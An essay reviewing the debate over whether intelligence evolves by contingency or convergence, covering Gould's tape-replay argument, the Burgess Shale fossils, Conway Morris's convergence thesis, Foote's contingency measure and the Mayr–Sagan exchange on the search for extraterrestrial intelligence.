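# Contingency versus convergence in the evolution of intelligence

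## The question, and what contingency, convergence and intelligence mean

In evolutionary biology, contingency is the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Convergence is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much of life's history each one explains, and intelligence is among the hardest cases. Humans are the only species on Earth that builds radio telescopes. Nobody knows whether a species with that ability was bound to evolve eventually or was a fluke, or whether intelligence on another planet would resemble human intelligence.

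Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, thought human intelligence was a fluke. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined returning life to an early state and letting evolution run again, which he called replaying the tape. He wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, that the chance of anything like human intelligence evolving again was "vanishingly small". Mayr and Sagan (1996), in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, disagreed about how likely such intelligence is. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist also at Harvard, reckoned that as many as 50 billion species may have lived on Earth and that only one had founded a civilization. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, answered that many different routes may lead to a creature able to build radio telescopes, and that together they could add up to a substantial chance even if each was unlikely. Simon Conway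 Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, goes further than Sagan. In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (2022), he argues that lineages arrive at the same solutions so often, and from such different starting points, that something very like a human was inevitable.

### How likely, and how alike

The four are not all answering the same question. The likelihood question is how probable it is that intelligence of a given grade evolves at all. The design question is how similar separately produced intelligent systems would be to one another. Suppose surveyors could visit a thousand planets, each with several billion years of life behind it. Intelligence would be rare but similar wherever it arose if they found radio-builders on only two planets, and both species walked upright, talked, and kept a large brain in a head. It would be common but varied if they found radio-builders on six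 hundred planets, some of them colonies without any central brain, some solitary, and some living in the sea.

Sagan's position is close to that of the second survey. He expected other civilizations and thought their members could have any chemistry, shape or size, as long as they could build the telescope. Conway Morris expects intelligence to be both likely and humanlike. Mayr thought intelligence was extremely improbable and expected life elsewhere to differ drastically from life on Earth.

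Writers have often confused the two questions. Sagan complained of an old argument, which he traced to the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, that an enormous number of unlikely steps produced the human form, no other planet will repeat those steps, and therefore no other planet has intelligence. This argument moves from premises about design to a conclusion about likelihood, which follows only if nothing except a humanoid can be intelligent.

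The answers are still related in practice. If many kinds of body can support a mind capable of building radios, such a mind can arise in more ways, and the results will vary more. If very few can, intelligence should be rare, and the rare cases should look alike. Some of Mayr's reasons for thinking intelligence is rare fit the second possibility. He held that only warm-blooded animals can feed an intelligent brain, and he cited the suggestion that human brains could grow only once mothers had left the trees and had their arms free for helpless infants. Conway Morris's view instead requires that evolution have few possible outcomes and be able to reach them from almost any starting point. The dispute over contingency is about whether evolution works that way.

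### Two senses of contingency

In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) identifies two different claims in Gould's use of "contingency", which he calls the unpredictability version and the causal-dependence version.

In the unpredictability version of contingency, evolution can start twice from the same ancestor in the same environment and produce different results. Natural selection can act only on the variants that arise, and mutations arise at random, in no fixed order. A mutation that would have helped a lineage may be useless if a different mutation arose first. Two identical populations can diverge for this reason alone, and once they have diverged far enough, selection has different variants to act on in each.

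Causal dependence is about whether different ancestors lead to different outcomes. Beatty explains it by contrast with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position does not show where it started. Gould denied that evolution works like this. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have the remnants of a pelvis, so selection in the sea did not erase all trace of their ancestry.

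The two versions are compatible, and Beatty combines them by defining a contingent history as one in which the earlier states were necessary, or nearly necessary, for the outcome but did not guarantee it. Evidence about intelligence could still support one version without the other. If the same early primates were put back into the same forests many times and produced a toolmaker only once, that would show unpredictability. Finding that primates regularly produce toolmakers, while lineages without a primate's hands never do, would show causal dependence. Both versions rule out a bowl-shaped history, in which selection brings every ancestor to the same result.

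Almost anything is contingent in a weak sense, so the debate requires a stronger one. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, call an outcome merely contingent if it depends on an event that might not have happened, however probable that event was. Life on Earth depends on nucleic acids, but that dependence involves little luck if nucleic acids form readily across the universe. An outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that would not recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. The opposing thesis, robust replicability, holds that major outcomes would recur even from widely different starting points.

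These claims are about what share of possible histories of life contain the outcome. In an infinite universe, even a very improbable outcome will occur somewhere, but it is still improbable. The share also depends on the point from which history is replayed. Powell and Mariscal point out that an outcome might be robust given complex many-celled organisms, while the cells those organisms are made of were an improbable accident. The question of whether intelligence was likely therefore has no answer until the starting point is specified. A history can also be mixed, with predictable results within a group such as the mammals and unpredictable results across the animal kingdom. Powell and Mariscal think Gould's view predicts this mixture.

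*Gouldian arguments and the sources of contingency* objects that philosophers usually define contingency without regard to the process that produces it, whereas positions like Gould's require particular processes to be responsible. Showing that life could have turned out differently is therefore not enough to show that Gould was right about why.

### Contingency without dice

Evolution can be contingent even if the laws of nature leave no events open. If determinism is true, replaying the tape from exactly the same state trivially gives the same history, including the asteroid impact. The contingency thesis is then about whether a later outcome would survive a slight change to some early detail. A fully deterministic world can be very sensitive to such changes, as the weather is.

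Contingency does not depend on whether anyone could foresee the outcome. Powell and Mariscal imagine an observer in the late Cretaceous who could predict the asteroid impact, the end of the dinosaurs and the spread of the mammals. That spread would still be radically contingent, because it would depend on an event that occurs in few alternative histories.

Gould described the replay inconsistently, sometimes as starting from "an identical starting point" and sometimes as altering an early event "ever so slightly". In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty argues that Gould meant the identical start and accepted real chance in nature. Beatty objects that the altered version leaves the source of the alteration unexplained, and so needs a small miracle at the start of the replay. He also cites Gould's irritation with undergraduates who insisted that chance is only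 a name for ignorance. Beatty is probably right about Gould, but the contingency thesis does not depend on Gould's view of chance. A determinist and an indeterminist could agree on how many slightly different early Earths would end up with a talking animal.

### Convergence and its neighbours

Two animals can resemble each other for several reasons, and only some of those reasons say much about what would happen in a replay.

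Homology is resemblance by inheritance. The glossary in *Conservation and co-option in developmental programmes* defines structures as homologous, in the historical sense, if they descend from a most recent common ancestor. A whale's pelvis and a dog's are homologous because both animals inherited the pelvis from a common ancestor, though whales have nearly lost it.

Convergence is similarity that was not inherited from a common ancestor. Ichthyosaurs, which were marine reptiles, and dolphins, which are mammals, both have flippers, but their common ancestor had none. Powell and Mariscal note that whether a trait counts as convergent depends on the level at which it is described. The flippers are convergent, but the forelimbs they evolved from are homologous, meaning that both groups inherited them from their common ancestor.

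Parallelism is repeated evolution through developmental machinery that the lineages inherited from a common ancestor. Sticklebacks, small fish that colonized many isolated glacial lakes, repeatedly lost much of their pelvic armour by switching off the same gene, *Pitx1*, which controls the development of the pelvic fin. The loss is therefore highly repeatable among sticklebacks, but it isn't evidence of how a creature without *Pitx1* would evolve. The standard definition of convergence requires only that the trait itself was not inherited continuously from a common ancestor, so it includes the sticklebacks. Anyone counting cases of convergence therefore has to say which definition they are using.

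Deep homology is harder to classify. McCune and Schimenti (2012), in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, give the usual definition: distantly related animals build very different structures with the same inherited apparatus for regulating genes. In the classic case, a mouse has a single-lens eye and a fruit fly has a compound eye of many small units, yet versions of one gene, *Pax6*, regulate the development of both. *Primer and interviews* describes an experiment in which researchers activated the mouse gene in parts of a fly larva where it is normally inactive, and the fly grew extra eye tissue there. The tissue consisted of the units of a fly's compound eye, which suggests that the gene mainly triggers eye development rather than specifying the eye's structure.

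The ancestor of mice and flies probably had light-sensitive cells and *Pax6* but no complex eye. Powell and Mariscal conclude that complex eyes are still good evidence of independent evolution, because *Pax6* does not determine the features that make the eyes alike. They add that it remains an open question whether light-sensing itself is replicable. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* describes the common explanation of such cases, which is that the ancestor had a simpler precursor that each lineage then used as a building block.

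The same doubt applies to minds. Crows, apes and octopuses all think with nerve cells, and Conway Morris observes that many of the steps towards a nervous system took place in single-celled organisms, long before brains existed. He takes this to show that brains were probable once their parts existed. A follower of Gould can accept these facts and still ask how probable it was that the parts would evolve.

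### What counts as intelligence

"Intelligence" covers at least three things in this debate, and the number of times it evolved depends on which one is meant.

Complex cognition is flexible learning, memory, planning or problem solving of the kind researchers report in apes, corvids (the crow family) and some cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives). Humanlike intelligence is intelligence at the human level, with language and open-ended reasoning. Mayr called it "high intelligence" and distinguished it from the "some intelligence" of ravens, porpoises and monkeys. Technological intelligence is the ability to build devices such as radio telescopes, regardless of the builder's body or brain. Sagan meant this by the "functional equivalent" of humans.

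Complex cognition has evolved more than once by most counts, but the number depends on the unit counted. Writing in the 1990s, Mayr found some intelligence in two classes of animal, birds and mammals. When he counted by phylum, a larger division that groups all vertebrates together, he found it in one and "doubtfully" in a second, which includes octopuses. Humanlike intelligence has evolved once. Conway Morris thinks Neanderthals most likely had it too, but they were such close relatives of humans that they hardly count as a separate case. Technological intelligence has also evolved once, and Mayr added that only one of at least 20 human civilizations ever sent a signal into space.

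Writers can easily shift from one grade of intelligence to another in mid-argument. *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*, a University of Cambridge summary of an earlier book by Conway Morris, reports his case that intelligence is an inevitable consequence of evolution, citing the social playfulness of octopuses and some birds. Yet in his 2022 paper, Conway Morris insists that the gulf between humans and even the cleverest animals is real and deeper than most people suppose. If it is that deep, playfulness in octopuses is evidence that complex cognition recurs, but very little evidence that anything else will cross the gulf. Conway Morris recognizes this difficulty and calls it a paradox. Just as often, writers make the opposite shift and infer that minds of any sort are rare from the fact that only humans have language.

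The grades also do not form a single sequence, because humanlike and technological intelligence can each occur without the other. A hive that built a radio dish would have technological intelligence without being humanlike, and humans had humanlike intelligence but no radio for nearly all of their existence. These differences matter because, as Powell and Mariscal argue, a less specific trait is more likely to recur across histories, other things being equal. Far more abilities would count as "some way of solving new problems" than as "language and open-ended reasoning", so the first could be close to a law of complex life even if the second were an accident.

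### One planet, one run

Powell and Mariscal describe an ideal study of these questions, in which we would watch life evolve many times from different starting conditions and count the outcomes. They also describe the obstacle, which philosophers call the *n* = 1 problem: we know of only one history of life.

Biologists therefore have to rely on substitutes for a real replay. They can run populations of microbes side by side in the laboratory, watch selection in wild animals, or simulate evolution on a computer, but it is unclear how far such results extend to changes that took hundreds of millions of years. Thought experiments can cover any span of time but prove nothing by themselves. Convergence seems to avoid both limitations, because separate lineages facing similar problems resemble repeated trials that have already run over these long periods.

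The trials are not fully separate, though, because crows, apes and octopuses share a planet and common ancestors. All of them are made of eukaryotic cells, the large cells with a nucleus found in every animal, plant and fungus. Mayr dated the first eukaryotic cell to about 1.8 billion years ago and called its origin an astonishing, unique event. Conway Morris answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that simpler cells already contained proteins essential for the cytoskeleton, the scaffolding inside a eukaryotic cell. Studying intelligent animals cannot settle this disagreement, since they all descend from that first eukaryotic cell. Finding a hundred more species as intelligent as crows would improve the estimate of how often animals become intelligent, but not the estimate of how likely animals were to evolve at all.

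Powell and Mariscal think that some convergences count heavily against Gould. But they concede that, without evidence from other planets, nobody can rule out that even the best examples depend on some undetected shared inheritance.

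## The Burgess Shale and Gould's argument from replaying the tape

The Burgess Shale is a fossil deposit in the Canadian Rockies. It is about 505 million years old and dates from the Cambrian, the period when most of the main animal groups first appear in the fossil record. Charles Walcott, an American palaeontologist, collected tens of thousands of specimens there between 1910 and 1924 and assigned them to known groups. Half a century later, Harry Whittington of Cambridge and his students Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris re-examined the collection and found several animals that seemed to belong to no known group. One was *Opabinia*, which was two inches long and had five eyes and a nozzle on the front of its head. Gould thought it so important that he originally called his book *Homage to Opabinia*. He published it in 1989 as *Wonderful Life*, and began his case against the inevitability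 of human intelligence with these animals.

### Gould's argument step by step

Gould's first premise is that Cambrian seas held a greater variety of anatomical designs than the whole animal kingdom does now. Palaeontologists call this variety "disparity", as distinct from "diversity", the number of species. A million species of beetle would be very diverse but not very disparate, since they all share one basic design. Gould argued that disparity peaked early, after which most of the designs died out and later species multiplied within the few that were left.

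His second premise is that the survivors were not better than the losers. Powell and Mariscal summarize him as arguing that no biologist looking at the Cambrian animals could have picked out the survivors by how specialized, complex or ecologically prominent they were. In *Contingency and Convergence*, his 1998 review of a book by Conway Morris, Mike Foote connects Gould's emphasis on chance to research suggesting that mass extinctions may favour completely different traits from those that help animals in normal times. If so, an animal could be very well adapted to normal conditions and still die out because it lacked a trait that had never mattered before.

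The third premise is that later evolution has to work within the survivors' designs. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould (1995) explained this with a metaphor from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. On a strictly Darwinian view, a population is like a billiard ball that rolls wherever natural selection pushes it. Galton instead compared an organism to a polyhedron resting on one of its faces. It still needs a push, but it can tip only onto certain other faces, so some positions are out of reach even if they would be advantageous.

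Gould concluded that a different set of Cambrian survivors would have led to a different living world. He closed the book with *Pikaia*, a small Burgess animal that he took to be an ancestor of the vertebrates or close to one. He argued that if *Pikaia*'s line had died out, there would have been no sharks, robins, orangutans or people.

The second premise is the weakest. Powell and Mariscal point out that Gould moves from a claim about knowledge (nobody could have predicted the survivors) to a claim about the world (their survival was haphazard). Fossils preserve little of an animal's physiology or behaviour, so the survivors may have had advantages that the fossils don't show. Gould's inability to find a reason for their survival is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

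Even if survival was a lottery, the probability of human intelligence depends on which survivors it required. In a passage that Powell and Mariscal quote, Gould supposes that only a few designs will survive and that all have an equal chance. If the human mind is the product of only one set of survivors, he says, it would probably not arise again in a thousand replays. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 25 designs and that 5 survived. Any particular design, such as the vertebrate one, would then survive in about 200 of a thousand replays. But there are 53,130 possible sets of five survivors, so if the human mind required the exact set that survived, it would probably not arise in any of a thousand replays. The story of *Pikaia* supports only the first calculation, in which one particular design must survive. To conclude that the chance was vanishingly small, Gould needs either a reason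 to think that the whole set of survivors mattered or a long series of further accidents.

Gould pointed to other accidents. Every land vertebrate descends from lobe-finned fishes, whose fleshy fins contained the bones that later became arms and legs. He thought these fishes were unlikely to survive, and without them there might have been no four-legged animals. Much later, an asteroid impact ended the dinosaurs' dominance. Mammals had lived alongside the dinosaurs for more than 100 million years and had mostly stayed small, and Gould thought their later spread was an unlikely consequence of the dinosaurs' extinction.

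Improbabilities of this kind multiply. If three events each had a one-in-five chance, about eight replays in a thousand would follow the path that led to humans. That figure is also the chance of intelligence evolving only if no other lineage could have reached it by another path. If some other fish could have evolved legs, or if dinosaurs could have evolved large brains, the chance of intelligence is higher. Gould's examples do not settle whether such alternatives were possible, because each shows only that a particular lineage might easily have been lost.

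### The fossil reply

Palaeontologists soon attacked the first premise. *Hallucigenia*, one of the oddest animals in Gould's book, turned out to be less odd than it looked. Conway Morris's 1977 reconstruction showed it walking on stiff spines, and Gould wondered whether it was a piece broken off some larger creature. In 1991 Lars Ramsköld and Hou Xianguang showed that the reconstruction was upside down and the spines were on the animal's back. It was probably a relative of the velvet worms, soft-bodied animals with stubby legs that still live in damp forests.

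Biologists have since classified many of the other oddities as members of stem groups. A crown group consists of the last common ancestor of a group's living members, plus all of that ancestor's descendants. Its stem consists of the extinct branches that split off earlier but are more closely related to that crown group than to any other living animals. Biologists assign animals to stems and crowns by looking for shared features that evolved in a common ancestor. On this approach, *Opabinia* is an early offshoot of the line leading to the arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs, rather than the lone representative of a lost phylum.

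Powell and Mariscal reply that this reclassification doesn't address Gould's question. Gould was interested in the combinations of features that made these animals unlike anything alive, and the method that sorts them into stems leaves those features out. We can't tell from an animal's place on the family tree how much its anatomy differed from that of its relatives. *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, belongs to the stem of the birds because it is closer to them than to crocodiles, the birds' nearest living relatives, but it was built very differently from a sparrow.

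Measuring disparity is a more direct test. In 1992 Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills scored Cambrian and living arthropods on the same anatomical features and found that the Cambrian ones were about as varied as the living ones. This counts against Gould's claim that variety has shrunk since the Cambrian, at least for arthropods. It also means that arthropods reached something like their modern range of form within a few tens of millions of years. In 2013 Martin Hughes, Sylvain Gerber and Wills compared 98 groups of animals across the fossil record. They found that groups tended to reach their greatest variety early in their history, leaving aside those that a mass extinction had cut short. Gould seems to have exaggerated the Cambrian peak, but he was right that variety of form often comes early.

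Powell and Mariscal argue that if the critics are entirely right and the Cambrian animals were never very varied, this would weaken the case of Gould's opponents more than his own. The opponents' thesis of robust replicability, when applied to body plans, requires that the best designs won a competition against many others. If only a small part of the physically possible range ever arose, that competition never took place, and today's designs have not been shown to be the best.

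The argument works against the view that competition selected the best body plans, but less well against the view that few body plans are workable. Few designs might have appeared in the Cambrian because the right mutations happened not to occur, in which case a replay could produce a different few. Or they might have been the only ones possible for early animals, in which case a replay would produce the same ones. A count of Cambrian designs cannot distinguish these possibilities. Powell and Mariscal are right that the reclassification leaves the dispute unresolved, because removing one of Gould's arguments for contingency doesn't show that evolution is repeatable.

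### The Crucible of Creation and the level of detail

Conway Morris had supplied much of the anatomy in *Wonderful Life*, and Gould had praised the Cambridge team's work. In *The Crucible of Creation* (1998), Conway Morris returned to the same animals and rejected Gould's conclusion. According to Foote's review, he accepted that evolution is full of accidents but called Gould's emphasis on them "trivial". He thought a replay might not produce any particular species of predatory snail, but would probably produce sea-floor predators.

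Foote thought the disagreement came partly from "a mixing of categories". Gould was talking about details and Conway Morris about general properties, so both can be right. Predation among animals, for example, is probably close to inevitable, but the evolution of *Conus*, a genus of sea snails that stun their prey with toxins, depended on a long string of particular events.

Foote proposed measuring how contingent a general property is by dividing the estimated time that conditions have been suitable for it by the estimated time that it has existed. A property that has existed for 200 million of the 400 million years in which it was possible scores 2, and one that has existed for only a million of those years scores 400. A higher ratio indicates a more contingent property, since a long delay suggests that the opportunity alone was not enough. Foote added that the waiting time should be weighted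 by the number of species alive at the time, because more species means more chances for the property to evolve.

Foote applied the idea to reefs and rated them as intermediate in contingency. Reefs have formed repeatedly, out of different organisms, but after a mass extinction new ones can take many millions of years to appear. He rated consciousness as highly contingent because, on present evidence, it has not existed for long.

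That second result is hard to interpret. Any property that evolved recently scores high simply because it has had little time to last, and Conway Morris had suggested that consciousness might become as common in the future as it was rare in the past. The score also depends on when conditions became suitable. If a humanlike mind needs a large brain, and a large brain needs a warm-blooded body and a rich diet, conditions may have been suitable for only a small part of animal history, and the delay would be much shorter.

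Foote's most useful example is about whales. Conway Morris had suggested that whales were a matter of luck but that large, fast, filter-feeding animals were more or less inevitable. Foote asked why such animals had taken so long to evolve. He suggested that mammals can feed at speed with their mouths open because they can completely seal the mouth off from the lungs, an ability connected with suckling. A reptile feeding this way would drown. If this is right, a very general way of life depended on a peculiarity of baby mammals. The case is weaker than it looked in 1998, since giant filter-feeding fishes such as *Leedsichthys* lived in the time of the dinosaurs, and fishes have no lungs to flood. Even so, it shows that we cannot assume a property is inevitable just because it is general.

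### Channels and details

Gould agreed that some things about life are predictable. Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, quotes him as writing that invariant laws of nature "set the channels in which organic design must evolve". An animal cannot evade gravity or the chemistry of carbon, for example. But Gould added that "the channels are so broad relative to the details that fascinate us". Beatty takes this to mean that the laws of nature constrain the outcomes of evolution only loosely. Elsewhere in his book, Gould wrote that almost every interesting event in the history of life was contingent.

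Which events are interesting depends on who is asking, so this can't be a discovery about evolution. Someone who wants to know why there are humans cares about details, but someone deciding whether to build a radio receiver to listen for signals from other stars cares about the much more general question of whether technological intelligence lies inside one of Gould's channels. Gould himself did not always ignore such general questions. *Gould's Laws (2015)* describes how he also campaigned for a palaeontology that looked for laws, and argues that he wanted a science of evolution built around higher-level laws.

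Beatty defends a version of Gould's thesis that may look stronger than the original, though he believes Gould meant his own to be just as strong. Gould emphasized that the details of life are contingent, and Beatty argues that the generalities of biology are contingent too. Chemistry alone does not explain why the Krebs cycle, a series of eight reactions that oxygen-using organisms use in breaking down food, is so widespread. Organisms need particular enzymes to run it, those enzymes evolved, and some species bypass two of the steps. Mendel's first law, the rule that each of the two copies of a gene goes into half of an organism's eggs or sperm, is also contingent. Some genes get into more than half, and natural selection could in principle make such exceptions common. Beatty concludes that biology has no laws of its own, because evolution can take any pattern it has made general and later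 make it rare.

Few biologists would go that far, but Beatty's examples support, from the other direction, Foote's point that how general a trait is and how contingent it is are separate matters. So it isn't enough for Gould's critics to say that he was only talking about details, and Gould could not show that intelligence is a fluke by showing that *Homo sapiens* is one. The likelihood of intelligence depends on whether it is more like predation, which evolution produces readily, or more like the venom of *Conus*.

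### Humanoids and intelligence in general

Gould had already drawn this distinction four years before *Wonderful Life*, in "SETI and the Wisdom of Casey Stengel", an essay on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in his 1985 collection *The Flamingo's Smile*. Darling's *Gould, Stephen Jay (1941–2002)* reproduces a passage in which Gould says that biologists who use evolutionary theory to rule out intelligent aliens confuse a specific outcome with a class of outcomes. He could give a good evolutionary argument that nothing like a human body would evolve elsewhere, but he could not extend it to rule out intelligence elsewhere. He left open the possibility that "intelligence in some form might pervade the universe".

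The biologists who shaped modern evolutionary theory often confused the evolution of humans with the evolution of intelligence. *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis* (Vakoch, 2013) surveys what they wrote about aliens. Simpson, to whom Sagan traced this kind of argument, wrote in 1964 that the fossil record shows no central line of progress from single-celled organisms to humans. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a geneticist, imagined a planet stocked with every form of life that existed on Earth in the Eocene, the epoch that began about 56 million years ago. He said humans would evolve again there only if the same mutations and the same selection recurred in roughly 50,000 genes, so the probability was practically zero. These are good arguments about *Homo sapiens*, but they provide almost no evidence about how often evolution produces a creature that can reason.

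Some scientists of that generation distinguished the evolution of intelligence from the evolution of humanlike beings. The geneticist Hermann Muller thought that intelligent aliens could have many kinds of body but that intelligence was a natural product of evolution. In 1981 the anthropologist C. Owen Lovejoy distinguished intelligence from humanlike cognition. He thought that intelligence might be quite common on other planets, but that humanlike cognition depended on our particular evolutionary path and would be much rarer.

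Darling reports that Gould cited convergent evolution as evidence that other forms of intelligence may have arisen elsewhere. Conway Morris later used the same kind of evidence against him. Gould also supported a search for extraterrestrial intelligence. *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Sagan, 1982), a petition published in *Science*, called for a worldwide radio search costing a few million dollars a year for one or two decades. Sagan's 68 co-signatories included Gould, the biologist Edward O. Wilson and the palaeontologist David Raup.

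Gould's signature on the petition does not show that he expected the search to succeed. The signatories said they held a wide variety of opinions on how common extraterrestrials are and agreed only that observation was the sole significant test. They rejected arguments from first principles as a substitute for looking. Gould responded in the same spirit to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that any advanced civilization would have sent probes to colonize the Galaxy. In a passage from a book by Stephen Webb, reprinted in *SETI?* (Gilster, 2005), Gould says that he has enough trouble predicting the behaviour of the people closest to him and will not claim to know what an extraterrestrial intelligence would do.

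All this may not fit with *Wonderful Life*, where Gould gave "anything like human intelligence" almost no chance of appearing in a replay. The phrase could mean intelligence with the particular character of the human mind, in which case the book repeats the essay's point about humanoids. It could also mean any intelligence at the human level, which would be a much stronger claim about likelihood, of a kind the essay had said such arguments couldn't support. Gould seems to have intended the stronger claim at least some of the time, since when he set up the replay he asked what it would show about the predictability of "self-conscious intelligence", without mentioning humans.

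The two texts are compatible even on the second reading, because *Wonderful Life* is about one planet and the essay is about the universe. If intelligence arises on only one living planet in a million, a thousand replays of Earth's history would almost certainly not produce it, but a billion living planets would produce it about a thousand times. Someone could therefore accept everything in *Wonderful Life* and still think a radio search is worth a few million dollars a year.

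In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould compares most of the human brain's abilities to spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces left over when a builder sets a dome on four arches. Artists at San Marco in Venice filled these spaces with beautiful mosaics, but the builders did not create the spaces to hold them. Gould argues that natural selection similarly enlarged the brain for a few reasons related to life on the African savannah, and the larger brain could then do thousands of other things. Reading and writing must be among them, because people did neither for most of our species' history.

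If Gould is right, the abilities needed to build a radio telescope were mostly side effects. A species elsewhere might evolve a large brain for its own reasons and get different side effects, which might not include mathematics. That would make it harder to predict technological intelligence from the advantages of being clever, and it gives some reason to expect separately evolved minds to differ. But Gould offers this as a likely interpretation of the brain, and he doesn't estimate how often a large brain that evolved for other purposes would be capable of science.

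## The 1995 exchange between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan

In February 1964, a few years after astronomers first listened for signals from other stars, *Science* published George Gaylord Simpson's sceptical article *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids*. Simpson (1964) advised scientists to study life on Earth because it would teach them more than hypothetical life elsewhere. Three decades later, Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan debated whether a radio search could succeed, and Sagan thought Mayr's case against such a search echoed Simpson's paper.

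### Simpson's humanoids

Simpson held that evolution works by mutation, recombination (the reshuffling of genes) and natural selection. As Vakoch explains, Simpson argued that the species these processes produce depend on every earlier stage in the history of organisms and their surroundings. If any stage had gone differently, later species, including humans, would have been different too. He called the search for intelligent aliens a gamble "at the most adverse odds with history", in a passage quoted on daviddarling.info.

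Simpson also estimated the odds by multiplying four probabilities, which he gave in words. He rated the chance that suitable planets exist as fair, and the chance that life had arisen on them as far lower but appreciable. He considered the chance that this life had evolved in a predictable way exceedingly small, and the chance that it had led to humanoids almost negligible. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who re-examined the paper almost fifty years later, could not see why Simpson required predictability. Whether the sender of a signal evolved predictably makes no difference to someone waiting for it, and Simpson seems to have counted the same doubt twice.

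Ćirković also noticed that Simpson used "humanoid" in two senses. Simpson defined a humanoid as an organism with intelligence comparable to ours in quantity and quality, and did not require it to have our anatomy. But he defended his low estimate by discussing the chance of "duplicating man" on another planet, which he equated with the chance of repeating Earth's history in all essentials. That chance could be far smaller than the chance of a humanoid as he had defined it.

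Ćirković restated Simpson's argument as a series of premises about the space of all possible kinds of body. Bodies like ours fill a negligible part of this space, and planets produce communicating species at a rate that increases with the size of the part such species fill. Simpson's conclusion, that we have almost no chance of detecting anyone, follows only if communicating species and human-shaped ones fill the same part. Ćirković thinks this last premise is the doubtful one, and Gould had objected to the same assumption in his essay on SETI. Nobody knows how much bigger the part for communicating species is. Ćirković suggests that it depends on how advantageous intelligence is and on how many evolutionary routes lead to a nervous system that can learn.

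He adds that communication requires more than detection. Ants can find the food at a picnic even though they can't communicate with the people there. A telescope might likewise pick up traces of a civilization that nobody on Earth could understand.

### Mayr's eight conditions

Guillermo Lemarchand, an Argentine radio astronomer, arranged the debate for *Bioastronomy News*, a newsletter of the Planetary Society, and the society's magazine reprinted it in 1996. Mayr opened by listing what had to be true for a radio search to succeed, so his list goes well beyond biology (Mayr and Sagan).

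| Condition | Mayr's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Life can originate repeatedly beyond Earth | Probable |
| 2. Other habitable planets like Earth exist | Probable |
| 3. The planet's conditions allow intelligent life to develop | Improbable |
| 4. Life there adapts towards high intelligence | Highly improbable |
| 5. It becomes intelligent enough to found a civilization | Improbable |
| 6. The civilization can send and receive signals | Improbable |
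| 7. Its members' sense organs can receive electronic signals | Improbable |
| 8. The civilization is long-lived and sends signals for a long time | Improbable |

Mayr said that multiplying the improbabilities of the six conditions gives "an improbability of astronomic dimensions". He thought supporters of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence had missed this because they were nearly all astronomers, physicists and engineers. In his view, physicists tend to assume that life will eventually develop intelligence once it has started.

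On the fourth condition, Mayr argued that high intelligence is improbable, and his main evidence was the millions of lineages that had failed to achieve it. Cells without a nucleus were the only life on Earth for 2 billion years and split into perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, but they did not produce intelligence. Fungi and plants never did either. Animals branched into 60 to 80 phyla, of which only the chordates (vertebrates and their closest relatives) led to genuine intelligence. Among vertebrates, only the mammals reached the human level, and among some 24 orders of mammals, only the primates did.

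Sagan later pointed out that the early single-celled organisms had not failed, since they are our ancestors. More generally, every stage of Mayr's narrowing repeats the same fact, because whatever has evolved in only one species has also evolved in only one order, one class and one phylum. A list that narrowed all of life down to bats, the only mammals that truly fly, would look just as impressive, yet flight also evolved in insects, birds and pterosaurs. The many stages of Mayr's list therefore add nothing to the already known fact that high intelligence evolved once.

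Mayr's comparison with eyes is better evidence because it counts eyes and intelligence on the same planet over the same history, so it doesn't depend on a guess about how many species have lived. According to Vakoch, Mayr had concluded from his own studies that eyes evolved at least 40 times in unrelated lineages. This suggests that evolution produces eyes far more readily than high intelligence, even though some of those lineages inherited the same genes for building eyes. But "eye" is a broader category than "high intelligence". A fairer match might be eyesight as sharp as an eagle's, which few lineages have. The comparison also shows only how rare intelligence is relative to eyes. If eyes evolved 40 times on a typical planet with life, a trait 40 times rarer would still evolve there about once.

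Mayr could think of two explanations for the rarity of high intelligence. Natural selection might not favour it at all, since millions of species get along fine without it. Or selection might favour it, but it might be extraordinarily difficult to acquire. To support the second explanation, he noted that the human lineage split from the chimpanzee lineage about 5 million years ago but acquired its large brain only in the last 6 percent of that time. He cited his 1994 essay "Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?" for the view that high intelligence seems to require a complex combination of rare, favourable circumstances.

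Mayr did not choose between the explanations that selection doesn't favour intelligence and that intelligence is useful but hard to acquire. If selection doesn't favour it, more time won't make it much more likely to evolve on a planet, but if it is useful and hard to acquire, a planet with more time or more species has a better chance. The late growth of the human brain fits the idea that intelligence needs rare circumstances, but it also suggests that large brains can evolve quickly once the circumstances are right.

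### Sagan's many routes

Sagan agreed with Mayr that life and habitable planets were probably common. Life had appeared on Earth soon after the heavy bombardment by asteroids and comets ended, and he took this as a sign that life starts easily. He admitted that this was "at best a plausibility argument" from a single example, and that technological intelligence had taken almost 4 billion years longer to appear. By the same reasoning, that delay should count as some evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve.

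Sagan's main reply was that many different routes could lead to a functional equivalent of humans, and that their chances add up. If there were a thousand independent routes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding on a given planet, at least one would succeed on about 63 percent of planets. With only ten such routes, the figure would be about 1 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the number of routes, which Sagan had no way to count.

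The routes to intelligence might also all require something like the eukaryotic cell, whose origin Mayr considered unique. If such cells evolve on one living planet in a million, the chance of intelligence on a living planet cannot exceed one in a million, however many routes follow. Sagan's sum counters the claim that our particular route through the animals was improbable, but it does not address an early bottleneck shared by every route.

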